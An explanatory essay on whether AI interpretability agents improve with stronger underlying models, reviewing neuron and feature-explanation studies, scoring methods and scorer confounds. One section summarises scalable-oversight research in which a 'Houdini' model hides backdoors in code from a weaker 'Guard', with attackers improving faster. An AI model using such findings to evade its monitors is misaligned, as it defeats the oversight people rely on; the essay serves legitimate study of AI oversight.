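# Do AI agents that investigate neural networks improve as the models behind them get stronger?

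## Interpretability agents and what it means for them to scale

A neural network learns its behaviour from data. Its developers choose the training procedure, but they do not choose, and mostly do not know, how the trained network computes its outputs. Interpretability is the effort to find out. An interpretability agent is a language model that does part of this work by planning and running its own experiments on another model, using tools, and reporting what it finds. The language model that drives the agent is its underlying model, and the model it investigates is the target model. The scaffold around the underlying model consists of the prompts, any fixed stages, the memory and the harness that runs its tool calls. Researchers at MIT's computer science laboratory were already building "automated interpretability agents" in 2023, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI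 systems*.

People want these agents because models are growing faster than anyone's understanding of them, and they hope AI progress will itself supply the labour to catch up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they work, and warns that it may widen with scale. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire expects the field to reach "scaling laws" soon, so that more compute predictably produces more understanding. The work may also suit agents. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls it a "dream problem" for them because the experiments need only a model and a computer, and an agent can test many of its claims by intervening on the model.

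But the same progress also makes the models under investigation harder to study. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves an investigator with less to read. We therefore need to ask both whether a stronger underlying model makes a better investigator and whether investigators improve fast enough to keep up with the models they study.

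### One investigation from start to finish

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to approximate a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its approximation of the activations h is b + Σ z_f d_f, where b is a constant vector, d_f is direction f, and z_f is the strength of that direction, which is zero for nearly all f on any given token. Each direction is called a feature and often responds to a recognisable concept. The features come without labels, and a dictionary can hold more than a hundred thousand of them for a single layer.

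*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that works out such labels. In one case, the agent investigated feature 9004 in an early layer of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google. It started with the texts on which the feature was most active and an existing label, which described the feature as expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting. That label was a one-shot explanation, meaning that a language model had written it in one pass from evidence supplied in advance, with no further experiments.

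The agent then proposed that the feature instead responds to informal French. To test a hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right and 12 matched controls that should not, runs all 24 through the target model and records the activations. One of its measures is Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation, where 0.8 counts as a large effect. Cohen's d was 0.00 for the original label and 2.53 for the best revision, which described informal French phrasing in discussions of technology. The agent ranked the hypotheses, reported the scores for each, and concluded that the feature has a single meaning.

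The original label described the topic of the texts but not their language. All four revisions mention French, so the correction looks sound, but one revision scored a d of −0.72 despite being worded almost the same as the winning one. The result depends heavily on which two dozen texts the agent writes, so one test of one hypothesis is weak evidence.

Other agents run much the same loop. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) instructs its agent to propose two to five hypotheses whenever new results arrive and to design experiments that distinguish between them.

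### Tools for looking inside and for intervening

The French experiment measured when a feature is active but did not test what the feature does. An investigator can test this with steering, which adds the feature's direction d_f to the model's activations h while it writes, so that h becomes h + αd_f, where α sets the strength. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando steered a base model with a feature their agent had interpreted as Spanish language and culture. Without steering, the model continued "Hello, my name is" with text about a Michael at the University of Iowa. With steering, it wrote about a Carlos going to study in Costa Rica.

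Features describe what a model represents. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a particular task. These are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-layer model that computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

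Activation patching can test an account like this one. It replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. Suppose an investigator runs the model on a string full of x's and on an equally long string with none, then copies the MLP layer's activations from the first run into the second. If that layer marks the x's and the averaging head relies only on those marks, the output should change to the fraction for the first string. Ablation is a cruder test that removes a component's contribution to see what stops working.

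All of these are white-box tools, since they read or change the target's internal activations. A black-box tool uses only the target's inputs and outputs. An agent with only black-box tools can still question the target, vary the wording and read the replies. Barez and colleagues point out that black-box testing is fast and broad, but can only confirm that a capability is present, never that it is absent. White-box analysis can in principle reveal more, but it requires more resources and its results are often incomplete. Many agents have both kinds of tool. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes letting the agent choose among them, arguing that no single method is best for every problem.

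### Ways of scoring an investigator

To say that one agent is better than another, researchers need a score, and they have four main ways of getting one.

The most direct way to test an agent is to give it a target whose answer is known. MIT CSAIL describes synthetic neurons with written definitions. An agent that can only feed words to such a neuron might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", see that it responds to "car", test planes and boats next, and conclude that the neuron responds to road transport. The evaluators then compare that answer with the true one, "ground transportation". For circuits, Khan and colleagues use small models built from programs whose source code is available. Others train a deliberate habit or goal, called an implanted behaviour, into a target and see whether investigators find it.

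Ordinary models have no known correct explanation to check an agent's findings against, so a second method measures how well the findings agree with experts' findings. The expert finding may be a published analysis of a circuit or a feature that a specialist picked out. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the features that agents select with those that experts chose.

Predictive scores don't require a reference answer. If an explanation of a feature is right, a reader who has only the explanation should be able to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use a version in which a language model receives the explanation and a shuffled set of texts, half of which activate the feature, and picks the ones it expects to activate it. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the picked texts that activate the feature)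 and recall (the share of the activating texts that the model picked).

Finally, a language model can act as a judge and grade the agent's explanation. Sometimes the judge gets only the evidence and rates how well the explanation fits it. Often it also gets the true answer and checks whether the agent's explanation means the same thing. Khan and colleagues have two judges grade each explanation as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and keep the lower grade.

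### Three inputs that can raise the score

An agent's score can go up because the underlying model is better, because it uses more compute, or because its tools and scaffold are better.

Whether a scaffold works at all can depend on the underlying model. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* introduces MAIA, an early agent that experiments on image models. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with OpenAI's GPT-4o after trying three open models of 7 to 19 billion parameters. The open models failed to write code that would run and lost track of the images in long prompts.

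More compute allows longer investigations or more of them. The agent that relabelled the French feature makes about 13 model calls and uses some 17,000 tokens per feature, compared with one call and about 700 tokens for a one-shot explanation. Goodfire also runs several agents on the same open question, because they tend to take different approaches and one useful insight makes the whole effort worthwhile. If each of k independent runs succeeds with probability q, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, so ten runs at 20% each give an 89% chance of at least one success. However, runs of the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, and someone still has to recognise the good answer among the ten. Goodfire names human checking as the main bottleneck.

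The biggest lesson Goodfire reports about tools and scaffolding is to give agents a live notebook. The target model stays loaded in memory, and after a trivial error the agent re-runs one cell instead of a whole script. New white-box tools can help too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool trained to translate activations into readable text. Agents equipped with it outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

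A comparison isolates one of these inputs only if the other two stay fixed, but they tend to change together. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents SAIA, a successor to MAIA. SAIA can write code more freely and display results more flexibly than MAIA, and it uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a GPT-4 vision model. If SAIA does better, that doesn't by itself show how much of the gain came from the newer model. Tan and colleagues gave ten agents identical instructions and the same interface to the target, but they ran two of OpenAI's models in one harness and the other models in another, and each agent decided how long to keep going. A gap between two of their agents may therefore reflect the model, the harness or how long each agent kept working. Khan and colleagues used a cleaner design, with four underlying models in one scaffold,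 the same helper code and the same limit on attempts to run a program, though prompts that suit one model may still make another perform worse.

Holding compute fixed also requires choosing a unit, such as calls or money. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project that explaining 1,000 features would cost $1.86 with GPT-4o mini and $124.28 with GPT-5.4, for the same number of calls. Giving both models the same number of calls favours GPT-5.4. With equal spending, GPT-4o mini could run about 67 times for each run of GPT-5.4, which could well change the ranking.

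### Scaling and keeping pace

Let p(a, t) be the chance that an investigator of capability a succeeds on a target of difficulty t, with compute, tools and scaffold held fixed. Performance scales if p increases with a when t is fixed. Investigators keep pace with their targets if p does not fall when a and t rise together.

The numbers below are invented. They give p for three generations of investigator, each tried on three generations of target.

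| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Investigator 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Investigator 3 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Every column rises from top to bottom, so performance scales on all three targets. A paper that tested the three investigators on any one target would report steady progress. But in the table's scenario, each new investigator arrives at the same time as a harder target, and the chance of success along the diagonal falls from 0.60 to 0.50 to 0.40. In the first step, the better investigator adds 0.15 (from 0.60 to 0.75 on the old target), and the harder target subtracts 0.25 (from 0.75 to 0.50). Investigators keep pace with targets only when the gain is at least as large as the loss.

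The closest published treatment comes from a neighbouring subject, the supervision of strong AI systems by weaker ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". They gave each model an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess, for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is

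p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. They then asked how each rating grows with a model's general ability, for which they took its score on a public chatbot leaderboard. Over the range where ability pays off they treat both relations as straight lines, and keeping pace becomes a matter of slopes: if both sides gain the same amount of general ability, p falls whenever the Houdini's line is steeper. Say the Guard gains half a rating point for each point of general ability and the Houdini gains a full one (again, made-up slopes). A rise of 400 points on both sides then turns an even contest into a 24% chance for the Guard, although the Guard has improved throughout.

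Which side improved faster depended on the game. In the party game Mafia, the detectives improved faster with general ability than the deceiver did. In a game where one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it, both sides improved but the attackers improved faster, as in the invented table. This was mostly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, and they did not hide them any better. These Guards were also not interpretability agents, so the method carries over to interpretability better than the measured slopes do. The Guards read code or took part in a conversation, and their opponents were trying to win, whereas most targets in interpretability research are frozen networks that are not competing against the investigator.

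Applying it to interpretability agents would require varying the target as well as the investigator. All ten agents that Tan and colleagues tested worked on the same model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, so their results can fill only one column of such a table, not the diagonal. It would also require a measure of t. Parameter count is the obvious candidate, but Barez and colleagues note that a model may also be hard to analyse because the relevant computation is spread over many components, or because a behaviour unfolds over a long stretch of text while most circuit methods explain one token at a time.

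## Larger models as writers of neuron and feature explanations

Before language models ran their own experiments on other models, researchers asked them to explain evidence that a program had already collected. In the best-known early study, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. A neuron here is a single number in the activations of an MLP layer, and GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of them. The study is useful because it varied the explaining model and the target separately.

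### Explain, simulate and score

The method uses three models: the target, an explainer that describes one of its neurons, and a simulator that tests the description. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first step. OpenAI ran 60,000 text excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. GPT-4 then received the five excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly, with the activation listed beside every token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

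Next, the simulator (also GPT-4) received the description and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token from 0 to 10. The prediction is an average over those eleven numbers, weighted by the probability the simulator gives to each:

â = Σ k · P(k), for k = 0, 1, …, 10.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron and about 0 if they are useless.

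A description can predict when a neuron is active without capturing what the neuron does for the model. The study therefore also used a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class. It overwrites the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the target runs, and measures how far the target's output probabilities move:

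ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean).

D(simulated) is the average shift in the outputs when the simulated activations replace the real ones, and D(mean) is the shift when the neuron's average activation replaces them. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average activation scores 0. The test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

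Most explanations were poor, with an average score of 0.151 (quoted in Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's announcement. More capable explainers raised the average, but GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did.

According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary, scores rose slowly when the team scaled up only the explainer and fell sharply when it scaled up only the target. This matches the invented table in the previous section and suggests that explainers may struggle to keep pace with larger targets. But the team did not scale explainer and target together, so these results don't measure the table's diagonal.

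There is also good reason not to treat the fall as a general rule about large models. Single neurons often mix unrelated concepts, so many have no short description. When Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain, the average score rose from 0.147 for the layer's neurons to 0.718 for the directions. Some of that gain is expected, because the search optimised the score itself.

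SAEs give a fairer test, because nobody trains them to be easy to explain. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared SAE features with neurons in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They measured how accurately a language model could use an explanation to tell correctly marked texts from incorrectly marked ones, where guessing gives 0.5. SAE features scored 0.76, while neurons scored only 0.62 even after the team kept just the 32 most active ones on each token. So how hard a target is to explain depends on how investigators divide it up as well as on its size, and a better division can offset some of the difficulty that size adds.

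### Letting the model choose its own experiments

Bills and colleagues' explainer could only describe the evidence it was given. Later in 2023, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues used *FIND*, a set of more than 2,000 functions with known definitions, to compare language models that had to collect their own evidence. Some of the functions are numeric, some transform strings, some respond to words related to a concept ("entities"), and some encode facts ("relations"). A relation can have an exception for the investigator to discover. For example, one maps countries to their capitals but returns "undefined" for countries in South America.

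The investigator has only black-box access to each function. For a numeric function f it must write code for a function g that matches f closely, which means

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1, for x from −128 to 128.

For entities and relations, the investigator writes a description. A fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model, the same one for every investigator, uses the description to try to pick the right example out of three, so random guessing would score about 0.33.

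Schwettmann and colleagues tested four underlying models. They also varied the evidence. In one condition the model chose all its own inputs. In another it received ten ready-made examples, two related to the function and eight not, and could run nothing. In the last it received the examples and could then experiment. The success rates were:

| Functions and evidence | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
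|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, own inputs | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Entities, own inputs | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Entities, examples only | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Entities, both | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Relations, own inputs | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Relations, examples only | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Relations, both | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 was the best investigator in every row of the table, but as an agent choosing its own inputs it still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The larger Llama-2 was hardly any better as an agent than the smaller one, despite having more than five times as many parameters. Both often invented a function's outputs instead of running it, and they averaged 1.4 exchanges with each function, against 4.1 for GPT-4, so they gained little from being able to run experiments.

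GPT-3.5 could explain good evidence nearly as well as GPT-4 but was much worse at finding it. On relations, GPT-4 scored 0.41 higher when each model chose its own inputs and 0.10 higher when both explained the same ten examples. On entities, its lead was 0.17 when the models chose their own inputs, 0.08 when they had only examples, and 0.01 when they had examples and could also run experiments. Schwettmann and colleagues noticed that models tend to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids.

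If this holds more widely, comparisons of one-shot explanations will understate how much a better underlying model helps an agent, and a good tool for supplying examples can replace some of the capability a weaker model lacks. The evidence is limited, however, because GPT-4 ran more experiments as well as better ones, and these functions are far simpler than most components of a trained network.

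*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to real neurons in image models. Its agent, MAIA, used a single underlying model, GPT-4V, and had tools to find, generate and edit images. The team tested it on 100 neurons or similar units in each of three image models. To test each label, a language model used it to choose image prompts that should activate the neuron, and the team measured whether the resulting images did. MAIA's labels beat those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels a fixed set of images without experimenting, and often matched labels from human experts who had the same tools.

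That result shows what GPT-4V could do with good tools, but it covers only one underlying model, so it can't be used to measure whether performance improves with stronger models. The ablation tests that Rott Shaham and colleagues describe concern MAIA's tools, such as its image generator. They expected the underlying model to matter too. MAIA still needed people to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on a few images, and they wrote that full automation would need agents better at reasoning about how to use their tools.

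### Gains that level off

Paulo and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, made the most careful comparison of explainers in this early literature. Their explainer was given 40 short texts on which an SAE feature was active, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote a description in one pass. They replaced the slow simulation test with tests that need less compute. In "detection", a language model called the scorer is given the description and predicts which of several texts activate the feature. In "fuzzing", every text has some tokens marked, and the scorer predicts whether the marks are in the right places. Half of the test texts activate the feature, so guessing scores 0.5 on both tests.

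They ran two experiments. First they changed the model that wrote the descriptions and kept Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. Then they kept the descriptions and changed the scorer. The medians were:

| What changed | Model | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Explainer | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Explainer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
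| Explainer | Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Scorer | Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Scorer | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Increasing the explainer's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised fuzzing scores by 0.06 and detection scores by 0.04. Switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time, added essentially nothing. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off. Scores also varied much more between features than between models, with the middle half of Llama 70B's fuzzing scores ranging from 0.67 to 0.86.

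Simple changes to the evidence had effects of a similar size. Showing 40 texts instead of 10 to Llama 70B raised the fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76. Drawing texts from the whole range of activations, instead of only from the strongest, raised it from 0.73 to 0.77. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

The plateau may mean that better models have nothing more to offer, but there are other possible reasons for it. Paulo and colleagues tuned their prompts on Llama 70B and say that Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it. Many features may have no better short description, which would fit the human labeller's scores. The tests may also be too easy, so that very good descriptions score no higher than good ones. The human's descriptions matched the models' in fuzzing but scored 0.36 in simulation, against 0.30 for the best model, so the models had room to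 improve on at least one test, though this comparison covered only 100 features. When a small embedding model used each description as a search query, Claude scored 0.70 and Llama 70B scored 0.67. All these results come from 2024 models writing descriptions in a single pass, so they are weak evidence about the far stronger models that now drive agents.

### When the scorer is what improved

The bottom half of the table is a reason to be cautious about many other results in this field. Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B as the scorer raised the fuzzing score from 0.70 to 0.76, even though the descriptions were the same. Replacing it as the explainer raised the score by the same amount.

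The reason is that a high score on these tests requires both a correct description and a scorer that can apply it. A weak scorer given a correct description, such as "idioms that express delight", will still miss some of the idioms, which lowers the description's score.

Suppose a team writes descriptions with one model, scores them with Llama 8B and reports 0.70. A year later, it switches to a newer explainer, also upgrades the scorer to Llama 70B, and reports 0.76. The change of scorer alone could have produced the whole difference, so the new explainer may be no better than the old one, even though the gain looks like what an explainer almost nine times larger would produce.

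The risk is greatest when one model does both jobs. If the two effects simply add up, Llama 8B explaining and scoring its own descriptions would get about 0.64, and Llama 70B doing both gets 0.76. The apparent gain of 0.12 would be double what the better explainer contributed. (The 0.64 is an extrapolation, and medians need not add up so neatly.)

A scorer's training also matters, not only its size. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, scored one set of neuron descriptions with two simulators. The descriptions averaged 0.61 with an 8-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned for the task, and 0.38 with Llama 70B, which was prompted without fine-tuning. Neither score is comparable with OpenAI's 0.151, because the target, the texts and the simulator all differ.

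Changing the scorer seems to affect rankings less than the scores themselves. In an earlier version of its work, from July 2024, EleutherAI found that scores from larger and smaller scorers correlate, and suggested that researchers might convert one to the other. Choi and colleagues' automated descriptions scored higher than a human expert's under both simulators (0.61 to 0.55 under one and 0.38 to 0.34 under the other). Comparisons within one study that uses one scorer are therefore usually safe. Bills and colleagues changed one model at a time, and Schwettmann and colleagues used one evaluator throughout, so the confound does not undermine their results.

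With a fixed scorer, however, a better description earns no higher score if it captures a pattern too subtle for the scorer to detect. Llama 70B scored both its own descriptions and Claude's in the comparison above, so this could explain some of the levelling-off. The problem gets more serious as explainers improve, and it is one reason to prefer targets with known answers.

### What prompts and training can make up for

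A weaker explainer may also do worse because of how researchers present the evidence. OpenAI's original prompt put an activation value after every token, which made the text long and hard to read. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler formats on the same GPT-2 neurons. The best, called Summary, shows the plain text followed by a list of the highly activating tokens, and uses 959 tokens per neuron instead of 2,338.

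Five of the paper's authors rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average rating rose from 3.49 with the original prompt to 4.31 with Summary. With GPT-4, it rose from 4.37 to 4.40, a difference within the noise. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was therefore 0.88 points with the original prompt and 0.09 with Summary. Simulation scores on random neurons show a similar pattern. With the original prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.121 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.096, while with Summary both scored about 0.124.

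A researcher who had tried only the original prompt would have reported a large benefit from the stronger model. Most of that benefit arose because the stronger model handled an awkward format better. But I would not conclude that GPT-3.5 matched the stronger model.

On 19 artificial neurons with known roles, GPT-4's explanations were closer to the true roles by about the same small margin under both prompts. Prompt wording also affected GPT-4's explanations of individual neurons. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* gives an example in which GPT-4, given the original prompt, said a neuron responded to phrases about successful performance, an explanation raters scored 4.6. Given the Summary prompt, it said the same neuron responded to conversational idioms, which raters scored 2.6.

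On a narrow, repetitive task like describing neurons, the right training can also make up for much of a small model's lack of general ability. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, write 50 descriptions of each of 2,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The descriptions varied widely in quality. For one neuron that responds to fragments like "ab" in "stab" and "CAB", five attempts scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the best description of each neuron. Before fine-tuning, the model needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match what it achieved with 50 afterwards. They then trained Llama 8B on the fine-tuned model's best descriptions, and it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

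### Models that explain themselves

All of these explainers read text about a target's activations. An explainer can also be trained to take the activations directly as input and explain what they mean. A model might be unusually good at this when the activations are its own. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea and includes a direct comparison between a model and a much larger related model.

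Li and colleagues took the direction of an SAE feature in the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, and inserted it into the explainer's input as if it were a word. They then fine-tuned the explainer to produce the feature's existing description. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has longer activation vectors than the target, so it also needed a projection, a matrix that converts the target's vectors into ones the larger model can use. The team either trained the projection from scratch along with the explainer, or first trained it to map the target's activations onto the larger model's activations for the same text.

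They tested the explainers on SAE features held out from training, using both a judge, which compared each answer with the existing description, and a simulator like the one above. They also tested them on complete activations and on the difference between the activations for two inputs, which are kinds of vector the explainers had never trained on. Scores are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Features, judge | Features, simulator | Complete activations | Activation differences |
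|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, new projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Itself, without fine-tuning | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The 8B model explained itself better than the 70B model explained it. With a pre-trained projection, the 70B model tied on the simulator score for features and came close on the judge's score. On complete activations, the 8B model scored 50.6 and the 70B model 33.8. Even the untrained 8B model scored 43.3 there, although that figure takes the best of five attempts.

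Li and colleagues call this advantage "privileged access". The table suggests that it comes from similarity to the target and doesn't require the explainer to be the same model. Llama 3 8B, the target's immediate predecessor, explained the target about as well as the target explained itself. Qwen3 8B, a model of the same size from another company, did much worse. Pre-training the projection nearly tripled the 70B model's score on complete activations without changing its general ability. Much of its deficit therefore came from the connection between the two models, and a better connection might close more of the gap.

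Two further tests used Qwen3 8B as the target. In the first, explainers predicted how activation patching would change Qwen's output, for example whether it would still complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France" after activations from a sentence about Rome replaced some of the originals. Qwen gave exactly the right answer 64% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 54%. In the second, they predicted how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "Hint: A" were removed. Qwen scored 83% and Llama 58%. The hint test involves no transplanted activations, so a poor projection can't explain Llama's lower score there. Qwen may just be better at predicting its own answers, which is a weaker ability than describing its own internals. Neither test compared the target with a clearly more capable model.

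Access to its own activations helped Qwen little without training. Before fine-tuning, it got only 5% of the patching questions and 9% of the hint questions exactly right. Llama needed little training data to explain its own features. With 0.8% of the training examples, it reached 71% of its final judge score, while Qwen, learning to explain Llama's features, reached 35%.

This suggests that general capability is not all that matters, at least for translating activations directly into words. It is much weaker evidence about interpretability agents, because they receive their evidence as text and numbers, need no activations in common with the target, and can run another experiment when an answer looks wrong. A strong agent can also combine the two approaches by questioning a version of the target trained to explain itself and then checking the answers. Li and colleagues say that such explanations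 need validation by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Self-explanation would also give a more capable target a more capable explainer. But the model's explanations might not improve as fast as its computations became harder to explain, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of explainer capacity and target complexity to future work.

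## Agents that revise feature explanations through experiments

In Schwettmann and colleagues' study of artificial functions, GPT-4's lead over weaker models was largest when each model had to collect its own evidence. Several teams have since built agents that collect evidence about SAE features and revise their explanations as they go. Most compare the agent with a one-shot explanation by the same model, which shows how much the experiments help but not how much a stronger model would.

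### An agent that only matched the one-shot pipeline

The least encouraging result comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, an AI alignment research programme. They started from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing one-shot explanations and scoring them by detection and fuzzing. They used five requirements of their own to check Delphi's explanations of the first 50 features in an SAE for layer 20 of the small open model Gemma-2-2B. An explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, take no more than two brief sentences, hold for edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

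Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input when the feature was about which token comes next. Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". The other three were unclear or far too long.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent with tools to address each kind of failure. It runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agent can look at texts that activate the feature strongly, weakly or not at all. It can write texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, pairs that differ only in the supposed trigger, and texts meant to disprove its current explanation. In one case it wrote sentences about music videos and found that the feature responds to recorded evidence, not to "video" in general. It can also check which tokens a feature promotes,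 steer the target model, score a draft explanation, and save notes to reread before it answers.

The experiments helped on some features that Delphi had got wrong. For example, Delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", while the agent correctly identified nouns related to television. But the agent did no better overall on the 27 features for which Parkhamchuk and Payne scored every method. They also asked interpretability researchers to explain these features using steering, their own test prompts and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated explanations and was also the scorer.

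| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Delphi, one-shot | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |

The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so explaining all of the roughly 16,000 features in this one dictionary would cost about $6,000 to $27,000. Some of the spending was wasted. On one feature, the agent tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its explanation 45 times trying to raise its score by 2%. In long runs it forgot early findings, and it sometimes replaced a correct explanation with a worse one.

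### A score ceiling or a faulty test

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that all three methods may be close to the highest scores these features allow. A feature's strongest activations often follow a clean pattern, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and noisier, and perhaps no short description covers them. Consistent with this, scores fall as a feature's activity spreads over more tokens. The best of the three explanations averaged 91.6% on the five features where one token accounts for at least half of all activation, and 76.7% on the five where no token accounts for even a tenth.

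Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote a simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept whichever scored highest, and it beat both Delphi and the agent. Some of that advantage comes from keeping the highest of several noisy scores, but higher scores than the best of three attempts were evidently possible.

They also report a correlation of 0.81 between the agent's scores and Delphi's, which they take to mean that the two converge on similar explanations. But the scores of two very different explainers would also correlate highly if some features were easier to explain than others. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) note more generally that scores of this kind make it hard to separate how interpretable a feature is from how well someone explained it and tested the explanation.

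The human experts scored 14 points below the agent. This gap is harder to explain by a ceiling, which could stop the experts from beating the automated methods but could not make them score lower. They trailed even on the features with one dominant token, where they averaged 70.0% and the agent 91.6%. Nearly all of their deficit is in detection and fuzzing, the two tests in which Haiku has to read and apply the explanation. On the embedding test, which numerically measures how similar the explanation is to the texts, the experts came within two points of the other methods.

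An expert carefully described feature 7 as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The description proved accurate in manual tests but scored below chance, with 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. If Haiku had failed to understand the description, the scores should have been near 50%. Reversing every detection answer would have raised the detection score to 69.5%, so Haiku may have applied the description backwards.

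For feature 1, Delphi's explanation was just the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates it, but this explanation scored 59%. For feature 11, the expert explained that the feature predicts a next word related to applications. This explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's, which described the input, scored 85.5%.

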